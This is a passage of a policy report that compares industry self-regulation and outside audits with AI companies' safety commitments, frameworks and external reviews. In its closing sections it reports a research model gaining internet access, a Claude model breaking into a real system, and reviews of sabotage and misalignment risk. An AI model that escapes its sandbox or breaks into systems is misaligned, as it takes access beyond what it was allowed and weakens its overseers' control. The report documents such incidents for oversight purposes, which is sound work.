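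Britain's environment department ran a voluntary reporting scheme for nanomaterials from September 2006 to September 2008 and received 13 submissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran its own scheme from January 2008 to December 2009. About 30 companies reported on some 130 materials, but only four companies agreed to join the more demanding half of the programme, which involved developing new safety data. The EPA estimated that companies had left out about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale.

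Not reporting was the sensible choice for most companies. Filing a report took staff time, showed the regulator whom to investigate and might give competitors useful information. A company that didn't report risked almost nothing, because the government did not know who was making nanomaterials and so could not tell who had failed to report. The industry had not had a disaster like Bhopal, and few people could name a nanomaterial company, so those that reported gained little goodwill.

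France made reporting compulsory in 2013 and received more than 3,400 declarations in the first year. That total includes declarations from distributors and counts many materials more than once, so it isn't strictly comparable with Britain's 13, but double-counting can't account for such a large difference. The EPA also gave up on voluntary reporting and issued a compulsory rule in 2017.

### Screening orders for DNA

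Companies that sell made-to-order DNA have a stronger reason to act, since a customer could use their product to build a dangerous virus. In 2006 a Guardian journalist ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA and received it by post at a London house. Three years later, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and check who their customers are. They say they account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

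This is a considerable achievement for a voluntary scheme, because screening costs money, delays orders and occasionally means turning away a customer. Members also respond to new threats. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The team worked with the software's makers on an update, which caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work.

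But a would-be attacker needs only one careless supplier. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. The consortium can expel a member that doesn't screen properly, but the company can go on selling DNA and might even gain customers who dislike answering questions. Most buyers can't tell how carefully a supplier checks other people's orders, so bad screening does a company little harm until something goes wrong.

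The American government has been slow to back screening with law. It issued guidance in 2010, which companies could ignore. In 2024 the White House tried to require scientists with federal money to buy only from companies that screen, using research grants as leverage much as NIH had after Asilomar. President Trump ordered a replacement for that policy in May 2025 and gave officials 90 days, but the deadline passed without one.

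At the start of 2026, no American law required a company to screen its orders. Early that year, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening compulsory. The European Commission had proposed a similar duty in December 2025 as part of a new biotechnology law. Britain published guidance in 2024 but left compliance voluntary.

### What made the difference

| Industry | Shared reputation | Threat of law | Power to expel | Can others see cheating? | Result |
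|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (Responsible Care) | Strong after Bhopal | Real, but rarely aimed at one company | Existed on paper | Emissions yes, compliance with the codes no | Probably fewer accidents, no faster cuts in pollution |
| Nuclear power (INPO) | Very strong | Constant, since the NRC can close a plant | Strong, since members need INPO for their insurance | Yes, through peer inspections | Much safer, with several causes |
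| American offshore oil before 2010 | Weak | Weak, since API shaped the rules | Not used to enforce safety | Rarely | Death rate over four times Europe's |
| Nanomaterials | Almost none | Vague | None, since there was nothing to belong to | No | Very few reports |
| Made-to-order DNA | Moderate | Uncertain | Weak, since expelled companies can keep selling | Only through test purchases | Wide screening with serious gaps |

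A shared reputation leads companies to agree to regulate themselves, but it doesn't ensure that they follow through. Companies' reputations were closely linked in both the chemical and nuclear power industries. Chemical companies could protect their shared reputation by looking responsible as a group, which let the worst members hide among the best. Nuclear companies couldn't rely on looking responsible, because a plant with a good public image can still melt down.

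The power to expel matters only if a company needs to be a member. A nuclear company outside INPO would lose its insurance, and an expelled distributor might lose its suppliers. A chemical manufacturer expelled from Responsible Care would have lost some prestige and the association's lobbying. This difference probably explains more about how well each industry policed itself than whether it had an expulsion rule, since the chemical association had one from the start.

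Violations have to be detected before anyone can punish them. Tuck School of Business lists impartial evaluation among the conditions for success, along with direct penalties and a forum in which members can revise the rules. King and Lenox want the penalties to come from "informed outsiders", because competitors may be lenient with one another or use the rules to hurt a rival. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care only because a law required factories to publish their emissions. They acknowledge that such a study would be almost impossible in most industries.

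The threat of law seems to be the most important condition, though five industries are too few to be sure. *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, explains why. Most companies may be willing to follow a code, but they will eventually stop if a minority refuses and gets away with it. Somebody has to be able to force that minority to comply, and a voluntary association usually can't. This is why accountants and electricity companies had to accept legal supervision of the rules they had written for themselves.

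Even so, having a regulator doesn't guarantee that an industry will police itself well. American oil companies had one too, but it had taken too many of its rules from their trade association to be much of a threat.

Like the nuclear companies, frontier developers are few in number, and a disaster at one could bring harsh restrictions on all. But King and Lenox note that regulation had reduced competition among the nuclear companies, so they could teach one another about safety without losing customers. Frontier developers compete directly for the same customers and staff. An inspection team on INPO's model would include people from rival companies, who would need to look closely at the host's most valuable secrets.

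## What changes when outsiders do the checking?

For nearly 25 years, American audit firms, which check the accounts that companies publish for investors, had competitors review their files. In 2002 Congress gave that job to a public board, so researchers can compare self-regulation with external oversight within one profession. The comparison is imperfect because other financial rules changed at the same time. A randomised experiment on polluting factories in India gives firmer results on a narrower question.

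### How auditors reviewed one another

Peer review of audit firms began as a way to avoid government inspection. After large accounting frauds were exposed in the early 1970s, a congressional subcommittee proposed official inspections of audit firms. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) recounts that the profession's main association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), responded in 1977 with a voluntary peer review scheme. Too few firms joined, and members voted once against making the scheme compulsory. They accepted compulsory review only in January 1988, after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, threatened to inspect firms itself.

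Every three years, a reviewer read an audit firm's manuals and the papers from a sample of its audits, then gave an opinion that was clean, "modified" or adverse. Firms could choose their reviewers, and more than 90% of the time they chose another audit firm.

*Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) collected 1,982 reviewers' opinions on audit firms from 1997 to 2007. Reviewers gave a clean opinion 96.8% of the time and an adverse one only ten times. That might just mean that most firms were good. The more telling result is that firms were significantly more likely to change reviewers after a modified or adverse opinion. Löhlein describes a survey in which almost half the firms admitted working on the selected papers before handing them over, and a fifth had been able to pick which audits the reviewer saw.

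The scheme lost its credibility after Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, collapsed in December 2001. That month, the audit firm Deloitte & Touche gave a clean review to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen soon admitted that it had shredded documents about Enron.

Peer reviews contained some information about which firms were weak, although reviewers rarely condemned a firm. Firms that received bad opinions tended to lose clients, and when public inspectors started work in 2004, they went first to firms that had done badly in peer reviews.

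### The public inspectors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects every firm that audits companies listed in the United States. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years. It is funded by fees on listed companies, not auditors, and the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. Under the old system, the AICPA funded the body that supervised peer review, then withdrew the money after a dispute over the body's authority. The PCAOB chooses its own inspectors, who can't be working for an audit firm, and it can fine firms or stop them auditing listed companies.

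The best evidence on whether audits got better comes from abroad. Many foreign companies list their shares in New York, and the PCAOB is supposed to inspect their auditors too, but some governments have refused to let it in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors that the board could inspect with auditors it could not. It found no difference between the two groups before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of having manipulated their profits. These differences appeared whether or not the country had its own audit regulator.

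Inspection is the most likely cause of the difference, because the groups looked alike beforehand. But countries that keep inspectors out may still differ in other ways, and an auditor could issue extra warnings just to protect itself.

China was one of the countries that refused PCAOB inspections, until an American law put its companies at risk of removal from US exchanges. Inspectors then found serious deficiencies in all four audits they examined at KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and in three of four at PwC's Hong Kong firm. Eight audits is a tiny sample, but the board said it often finds deficiency rates this high when it first inspects a country's auditors.

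Investors seem to have noticed the change as well. The PCAOB began inspecting different audit firms at different times, and Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used the differences in timing to separate the effect of inspections from that of other reforms. After inspections started, share prices moved almost 20% more in response to a given surprise in a company's profits, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz had advised it. The result also reflects what investors believed, which may have been wrong.

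Other evidence is mixed. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* found that inspection reports could be used to tell good auditors from bad ones, but found no evidence that peer review opinions could. Yet a study of insurance claims against audit firms found that firms whose peer reviews reported more weaknesses had more failed audits. Some of the improvement may also have come from firms leaving the market. Almost half of small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies between 2002 and 2004, and those that left tended to be worse than those that stayed.

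Löhlein compared 47 studies and concluded that both peer review and public inspection were associated with better audits, though many findings conflicted. He wrote on the LSE's blog that nobody had yet shown that government inspection made major accounting scandals less likely. Such scandals are rare, so it would take decades to find out.

The public also learned less from the new system in one respect. By law, the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm addresses them within a year, and it gives no overall grade. Lennox and Pittman found that clients did not respond to the early inspection reports, although they had responded to peer reviews. Some later researchers did find a response to inspection reports.

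### Has the inspector gone soft?

The PCAOB is independent of auditors but not of the government. Since President Trump returned to office, the SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). In 2022 and 2023, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms. That share fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, it fell from 37% to 5% in two years.

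The article puts the odds of the latest fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation if the inspectors chose similar audits in both years, but the fall could reflect either better auditing or weaker inspection. Firms can contest draft findings, and the law keeps those exchanges secret. The PCAOB published an analysis of the improvement in 2025 but not in 2026. The article suggests that inspectors were lenient, while admitting that this is speculation. The suspicion is reasonable, but outsiders can't check it because the exchanges are secret.

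### Gujarat stops factories choosing their auditors

American companies still choose and pay their own auditors, a conflict of interest that the PCAOB left in place. Researchers tested the effect of changing this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 a court order had required Gujarat's more polluting factories to pay private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution board. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

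Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution board on an experiment covering 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. About half carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees, which was enough to do the job.
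- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked factories under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of airborne particle readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had also reported 73% of readings just below the limit, compared with 19% in the re-checks. The auditors were apparently inventing numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

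The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Averages for all the pollutants show what this meant for an official reading the reports:

| Out of every 100 readings | Factory chooses and pays | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Really over the limit | 44 | 38 |
| Over the limit, and the auditor says so | 15 | 33 |
| Over the limit, but the auditor reports compliance | 29 | 5 |
| Share of "compliant" reports that are false | 34% | 8% |

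These figures assume that the re-checks were accurate and that auditors almost never reported a clean factory as dirty. Under the old system, an official without an audit could have put the chance that a reading was within the limit at 56%. A report of compliance raised that only to 66%. Under the reformed system, a report of compliance raised the chance from 62% to 92%.

The same problem can arise wherever a company picks its own auditor. A clean report is weak evidence of compliance if auditors would also have passed many of the bad cases. Nobody can tell how many from the reports alone, so somebody has to repeat a sample of the measurements. Results clustered just under a limit are a useful warning, but only where the auditor has to report a number and not just a pass.

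Some auditors worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at factories in the reformed system than at the others, so they already knew how to do an honest audit, and the change can't be due to better auditors volunteering for the reformed system.

### What the factories did about it

Factories in the reformed group also polluted less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Duflo and colleagues report it as 0.21 standard deviations, nearly all of it in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the reduction, and limiting their influence lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

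The cuts came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest reports gave the worst polluters the most reason to cut, because the pollution board penalized extreme violations far more often than small ones. A factory slightly over the limit received a closure warning or lost its power supply less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 70% for one at over ten times the limit.

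The blogger gulzar05 (2015) complained that nobody needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better than auditors hired by polluters. The old system was certainly a weak standard of comparison, but it was also normal. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

A better objection is that the researchers tested the four changes together. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, but the experiment can't show how well the other changes would work separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, for example, a factory could still bribe its randomly assigned auditor.

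Gujarat adopted only part of the package. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random and the state has set their fees. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the board had not introduced on-site re-checks four years later. Officials in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the scheme but made no changes, and factories there continued to certify their own compliance.

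### Power companies lose the option to ignore their own rules

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, an alarm system failed, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. The industry's own organization, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), had already written reliability standards. Investigators found that companies had broken several of them, but NERC could do little because the standards were voluntary.

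Congress kept the industry's experts but made their rules binding. NERC still writes the standards, and since 2007 it has been able to fine companies that break them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the standards and can order new ones. In an article for the think tank CEPA, Christopher Covino recommends this supervised self-regulation as a model for AI. He argues that Congress would accept it more readily than a new regulator, but he offers no evidence on whether this arrangement made the grid more reliable.

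That evidence is hard to get. The eastern grid has not had another blackout on the scale of 2003, but it is hard to tell whether the new rules are the reason. They covered the whole country at once, so there is no region without them to use as a comparison, and companies also improved their equipment. Even with the rules in place, a blackout in the south-west cut off 2.7 million customers in 2011.

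Federal supervision made the electricity industry's rules enforceable, but it did not make the industry write the necessary ones in time. After power plants froze in Texas in February 2011, federal and NERC staff recommended that owners protect their equipment against the cold, but binding standards for cold weather took effect only in 2023. In 2021, many plants failed again in a worse freeze, and more than 200 people died.

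### Boeing certifies its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner design sold by an American manufacturer. It lacks the staff to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, but from 2009 it let Boeing select and manage them. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees.

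Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't know this when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

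The FAA could legally refuse to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but it had given up much of its ability to examine what it was certifying. It first delegated about a third of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing, and by late 2016 it had delegated nearly nine-tenths. In a survey that year of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve these employees individually again and banning companies from pressuring them.

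Delegation can work. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became very safe. Most of that work concerned familiar parts and established tests, where mistakes were easier to spot. MCAS was new, and its danger depended on how several teams' decisions interacted.

### Which features did the work?

The evidence is strongest for independence, because auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly when factories no longer chose or paid them. American companies still hire their own auditors, but audits seem to have improved once public inspectors began checking the auditors' work. A regulator that can't remove a conflict of interest may therefore still be able to limit the damage by inspecting auditors' work.

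Independent inspectors do little good without access to what they are checking. The foreign auditors in Lamoreaux's study differed in whether inspectors could examine their work, and the FAA approved software it did not fully understand. Penalties seem to determine how much the inspected companies change. In Gujarat, moderately polluting factories also had more honest auditors, but they had little reason to cut their pollution.

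These findings come from industries that mostly know what to measure. An engineering college can repeat a pollution reading ten days later and expect a similar number. In a young field, two competent inspectors may honestly disagree, which makes it hard to reward accuracy or punish inaccuracy. The failed pathogen test in the earlier example is one of the easier results to check, because an outsider could rerun a random fifth of the questions. A company's judgement that its model will not deceive people would be much harder to re-check.

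A young field also has fewer people to do the checking. Gujarat could assign auditors at random from around 40 firms, but if there were only three or four, a company would have a good chance of getting the one it wanted. The PCAOB's inspectors averaged 12 years' experience in audit firms, and critics still complained that it had given up expertise for independence. Nobody has that much experience with a technology that is only a few years old.

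Timing may be the largest difference. Inspectors of audits and factories examine a sample of past work and come back later, which suits harms that recur and can be corrected. If a single release could do irreversible damage, it has to be checked beforehand, as aircraft are. The 737 MAX is therefore the closer precedent for frontier AI, and a reason not to let developers certify whatever is new about their own models.

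## Have AI companies kept their own promises?

AI companies began making public promises about safety years before any law required them to, so there is now a record to check. Nobody inspects these companies as the PCAOB inspects audit firms, and most of the evidence is what they publish about themselves. On that evidence, they have usually kept promises that took little effort and were publicly visible, but have done worse on promises that would slow them down or let other people check their work.

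### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test models before release, share information about dangers, protect model weights from theft and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated content, report what their models could do, study harms to society and apply AI to problems such as cancer. The promises were to last until laws covered the same issues, and the White House set up no way to monitor whether companies kept them.

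In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had met them. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

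The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The scores for individual promises are more revealing:

| What companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
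| Report uses the model is unsuitable for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the risks listed in the commitment | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams real authority or resources | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models, and all belonged to a forum because they had joined the same government consortium. Far fewer could show that they had shared non-public information with the government or given a safety team power over a product.

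Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none met all three indicators.) Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, averaging 34%, which is surprising because a reward scheme works better when people know about it.

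A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company might guard its model weights well and prefer not to explain how, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed something about how they protect theirs. The scoring was generous elsewhere. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling such content. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

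The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The reverse happened with Responsible Care, which attracted the more polluting chemical companies. But the Forum's members were also among the largest companies and probably publish more about everything. The scores also can't show whether signing changed what any company did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign were already closer to meeting the commitments.

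OpenAI's high score also leaves out a promise the company made the same month. It said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team had never received that share.

In September 2026, six companies signed a second White House agreement, President Trump's accord on "super intelligence". It is also voluntary, but it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Audits address the main fault in the 2023 commitments if the auditors can publish their findings. The White House was considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"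 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms more critically as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

### Who met the Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise, and four others joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would measure severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable and what it would do as a model approached that level. Each company also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

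Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before they signed the commitments in Seoul. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs days before the Paris summit. Elon Musk's xAI produced a draft on time and promised a finished version within three months, but took six. By the end of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangers from advanced AI, counted twelve companies with a framework. Mistral, the leading French AI company, and China's Zhipu had also signed in Seoul but were not among the twelve.

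This is a better result than the nanomaterial schemes achieved, probably because everyone knew who had signed and when the deadline was. But publishing a framework is the easy part, because each company sets its own limits and decides whether it has reached them.

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, to the public about three weeks before publishing any safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was honouring them. The text of the promises set no deadline for publishing a particular model's test results, so it did little to settle the dispute.

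The Future of Life Institute grades companies on a broader set of questions. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and five others, including Meta and xAI, got a D or slightly worse. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems smarter than people. Outside experts set the grades, but the institute chose the questions and campaigns for tighter control of AI, so the ranking of companies is probably more informative than the letter grades.

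Early in 2026 METR ran a pilot exercise that went deeper than grading published documents. It assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The four competitors let METR examine this sensitive subject, though no law required them to. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR reported that, with a few exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

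### Councils and boards the companies chose

Companies have also appointed outsiders to watch over them. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technology. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

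The reviewers of DeepMind Health lasted longer and had more resources and access. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, set up the panel in 2016, when it was handling the records of 1.6 million patients from a London hospital group. The reviewers had a budget, could look into the company's work and published annual reports, some of them critical. In 2018 they pressed DeepMind to be clearer about its relationship with Google. DeepMind had promised to keep patients' data separate from Google, but that November Google announced that it would absorb the health unit. DeepMind said that the hospitals would still control the data, but the panel it had appointed to check such assurances came to an end.

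OpenAI's board had far more power than either of these bodies. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. In November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for being "not consistently candid" with them. Investors objected, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of these employees stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

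Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, writes that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left since the board was replaced. He also sees a weakness in the chief executive appointing the group that advised on dangerous models, because the board relied on that group to learn about the dangers. He proposes protecting the group's members from dismissal, having the board confirm their appointments, and paying them from a separate fund.

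Those changes would help an engineer with a bad test result, because the people hearing her report could not lose their jobs for taking it seriously. They might not have helped the directors, who already had the legal right to remove Altman but could not run the company without its staff. Google's employees had used the same kind of collective pressure against Project Maven, so developers can use their bargaining power to defeat overseers as well as managers.

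### Anthropic rewrites its safety policy

Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. It was the first framework of the type that companies later promised in Seoul. Anthropic promised not to train or release more dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a third version of the policy, in which it no longer promises to stop on its own whenever it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits the company to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models, with outside review in some cases. Thomas quotes Anthropic's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing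 ahead".

There is a serious argument for this change. If the most careful company stops and the others continue, less careful companies will build the most capable models, and the careful one will lose its influence over them. But competitors were also racing in 2023, and the promise was meant to bind Anthropic even when stopping would put it at a disadvantage. The change is also hard to reconcile with the promise companies made in Seoul not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits.

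OpenAI had similarly revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change and judges that relaxing them would not add much to the overall risk. Thomas adds that OpenAI cut the time it spent on safety tests before release.

Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, included the new policy in a list of Anthropic's recent failings. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, answered him at length in October. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed choices that had cost the company money, such as strict filters on biological questions and support for California's SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular.

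Flexibility is reasonable in a young field, and Collingridge would have approved of rules that are easy to correct, but Anthropic corrects its own rules. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists further changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Some thresholds may well have needed revision as models changed, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a change was made to improve the rules or to keep to the release schedule.

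### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI did show restraint later that year. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. When it resumed, it cut frontier training off from the live internet and set up a system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

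No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Amodei had called for slower AI development in September, and in a second essay on 30 November he disclosed that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covers the essay, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage about the delay. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and to protect its weights better.

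Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also delayed the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a much smaller effect from the training delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) praises the essay but puts the median postponement of dangerous capabilities at two to three days. One likely reason for the gap is that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so much of the progress will still be there when pretraining starts. The group wants a pause in AI research followed by an international agreement, and believes making the risk very small would take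 many years of slower development.

Both figures can be right, because one describes the loss to Anthropic and the other the benefit to the world. A company can give up six weeks of its lead and hardly change when dangerous systems arrive. The gap between the two figures illustrates the collective-action problem. However, the estimate of two to three days comes from a model and depends heavily on its assumptions.

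Thomas wrote in April that competition had left Anthropic "no choice" about abandoning its commitments. The delay suggests that this was too strong, since competition was no weaker in November. But Anthropic chose when to stop, for how long and what would count as enough improvement, and it could have restarted in December without breaking any rule.

### METR reads the risk report

Anthropic began inviting outside reviewers on a small scale. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models undermining human control was very low. Anthropic published METR's review alongside the report, as practice for duties it might later take on. In the next review, in May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed a very low risk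 of catastrophe.

In its 186-page August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. The company also admitted that one of its filters for chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months. It would probably have left this out if it cared only about appearances.

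METR reviewed the misalignment section that October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read the internal version of the report and had no wider access to the company. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR changed some wording but no conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

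Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. This combination is worrying because capabilities are improving quickly, which will weaken the main reason for thinking the risk is low.

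METR read the internal report, a modest form of access, and found examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

By then Anthropic had agreed to let METR see much more. Akinai (2026) reports on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that six METR staff had, from October, nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks. Anthropic gave up any veto over their risk analysis.

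Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information. It used this right on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted that finding with Amodei's calls to slow down.

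Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a method for speeding up AI research would be dangerous as well as valuable. But the redactions mean readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument, so they need to be able to trust METR.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues against relying on METR as a check on the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify people with such ties, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted METR. The last point is the strongest, because the reviewers of DeepMind Health also had access and independence of opinion until the company reorganised.

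However, METR's published work doesn't suggest that friendship has made it lenient. It rejected the reasoning in the February report and criticised the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold by July. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

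Preparing records for outsiders can also expose problems the company has overlooked. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering records for METR found a set that their own search had missed, which included a fourth case of a Claude model breaking into a real system.

### Broken promises, lasting practices

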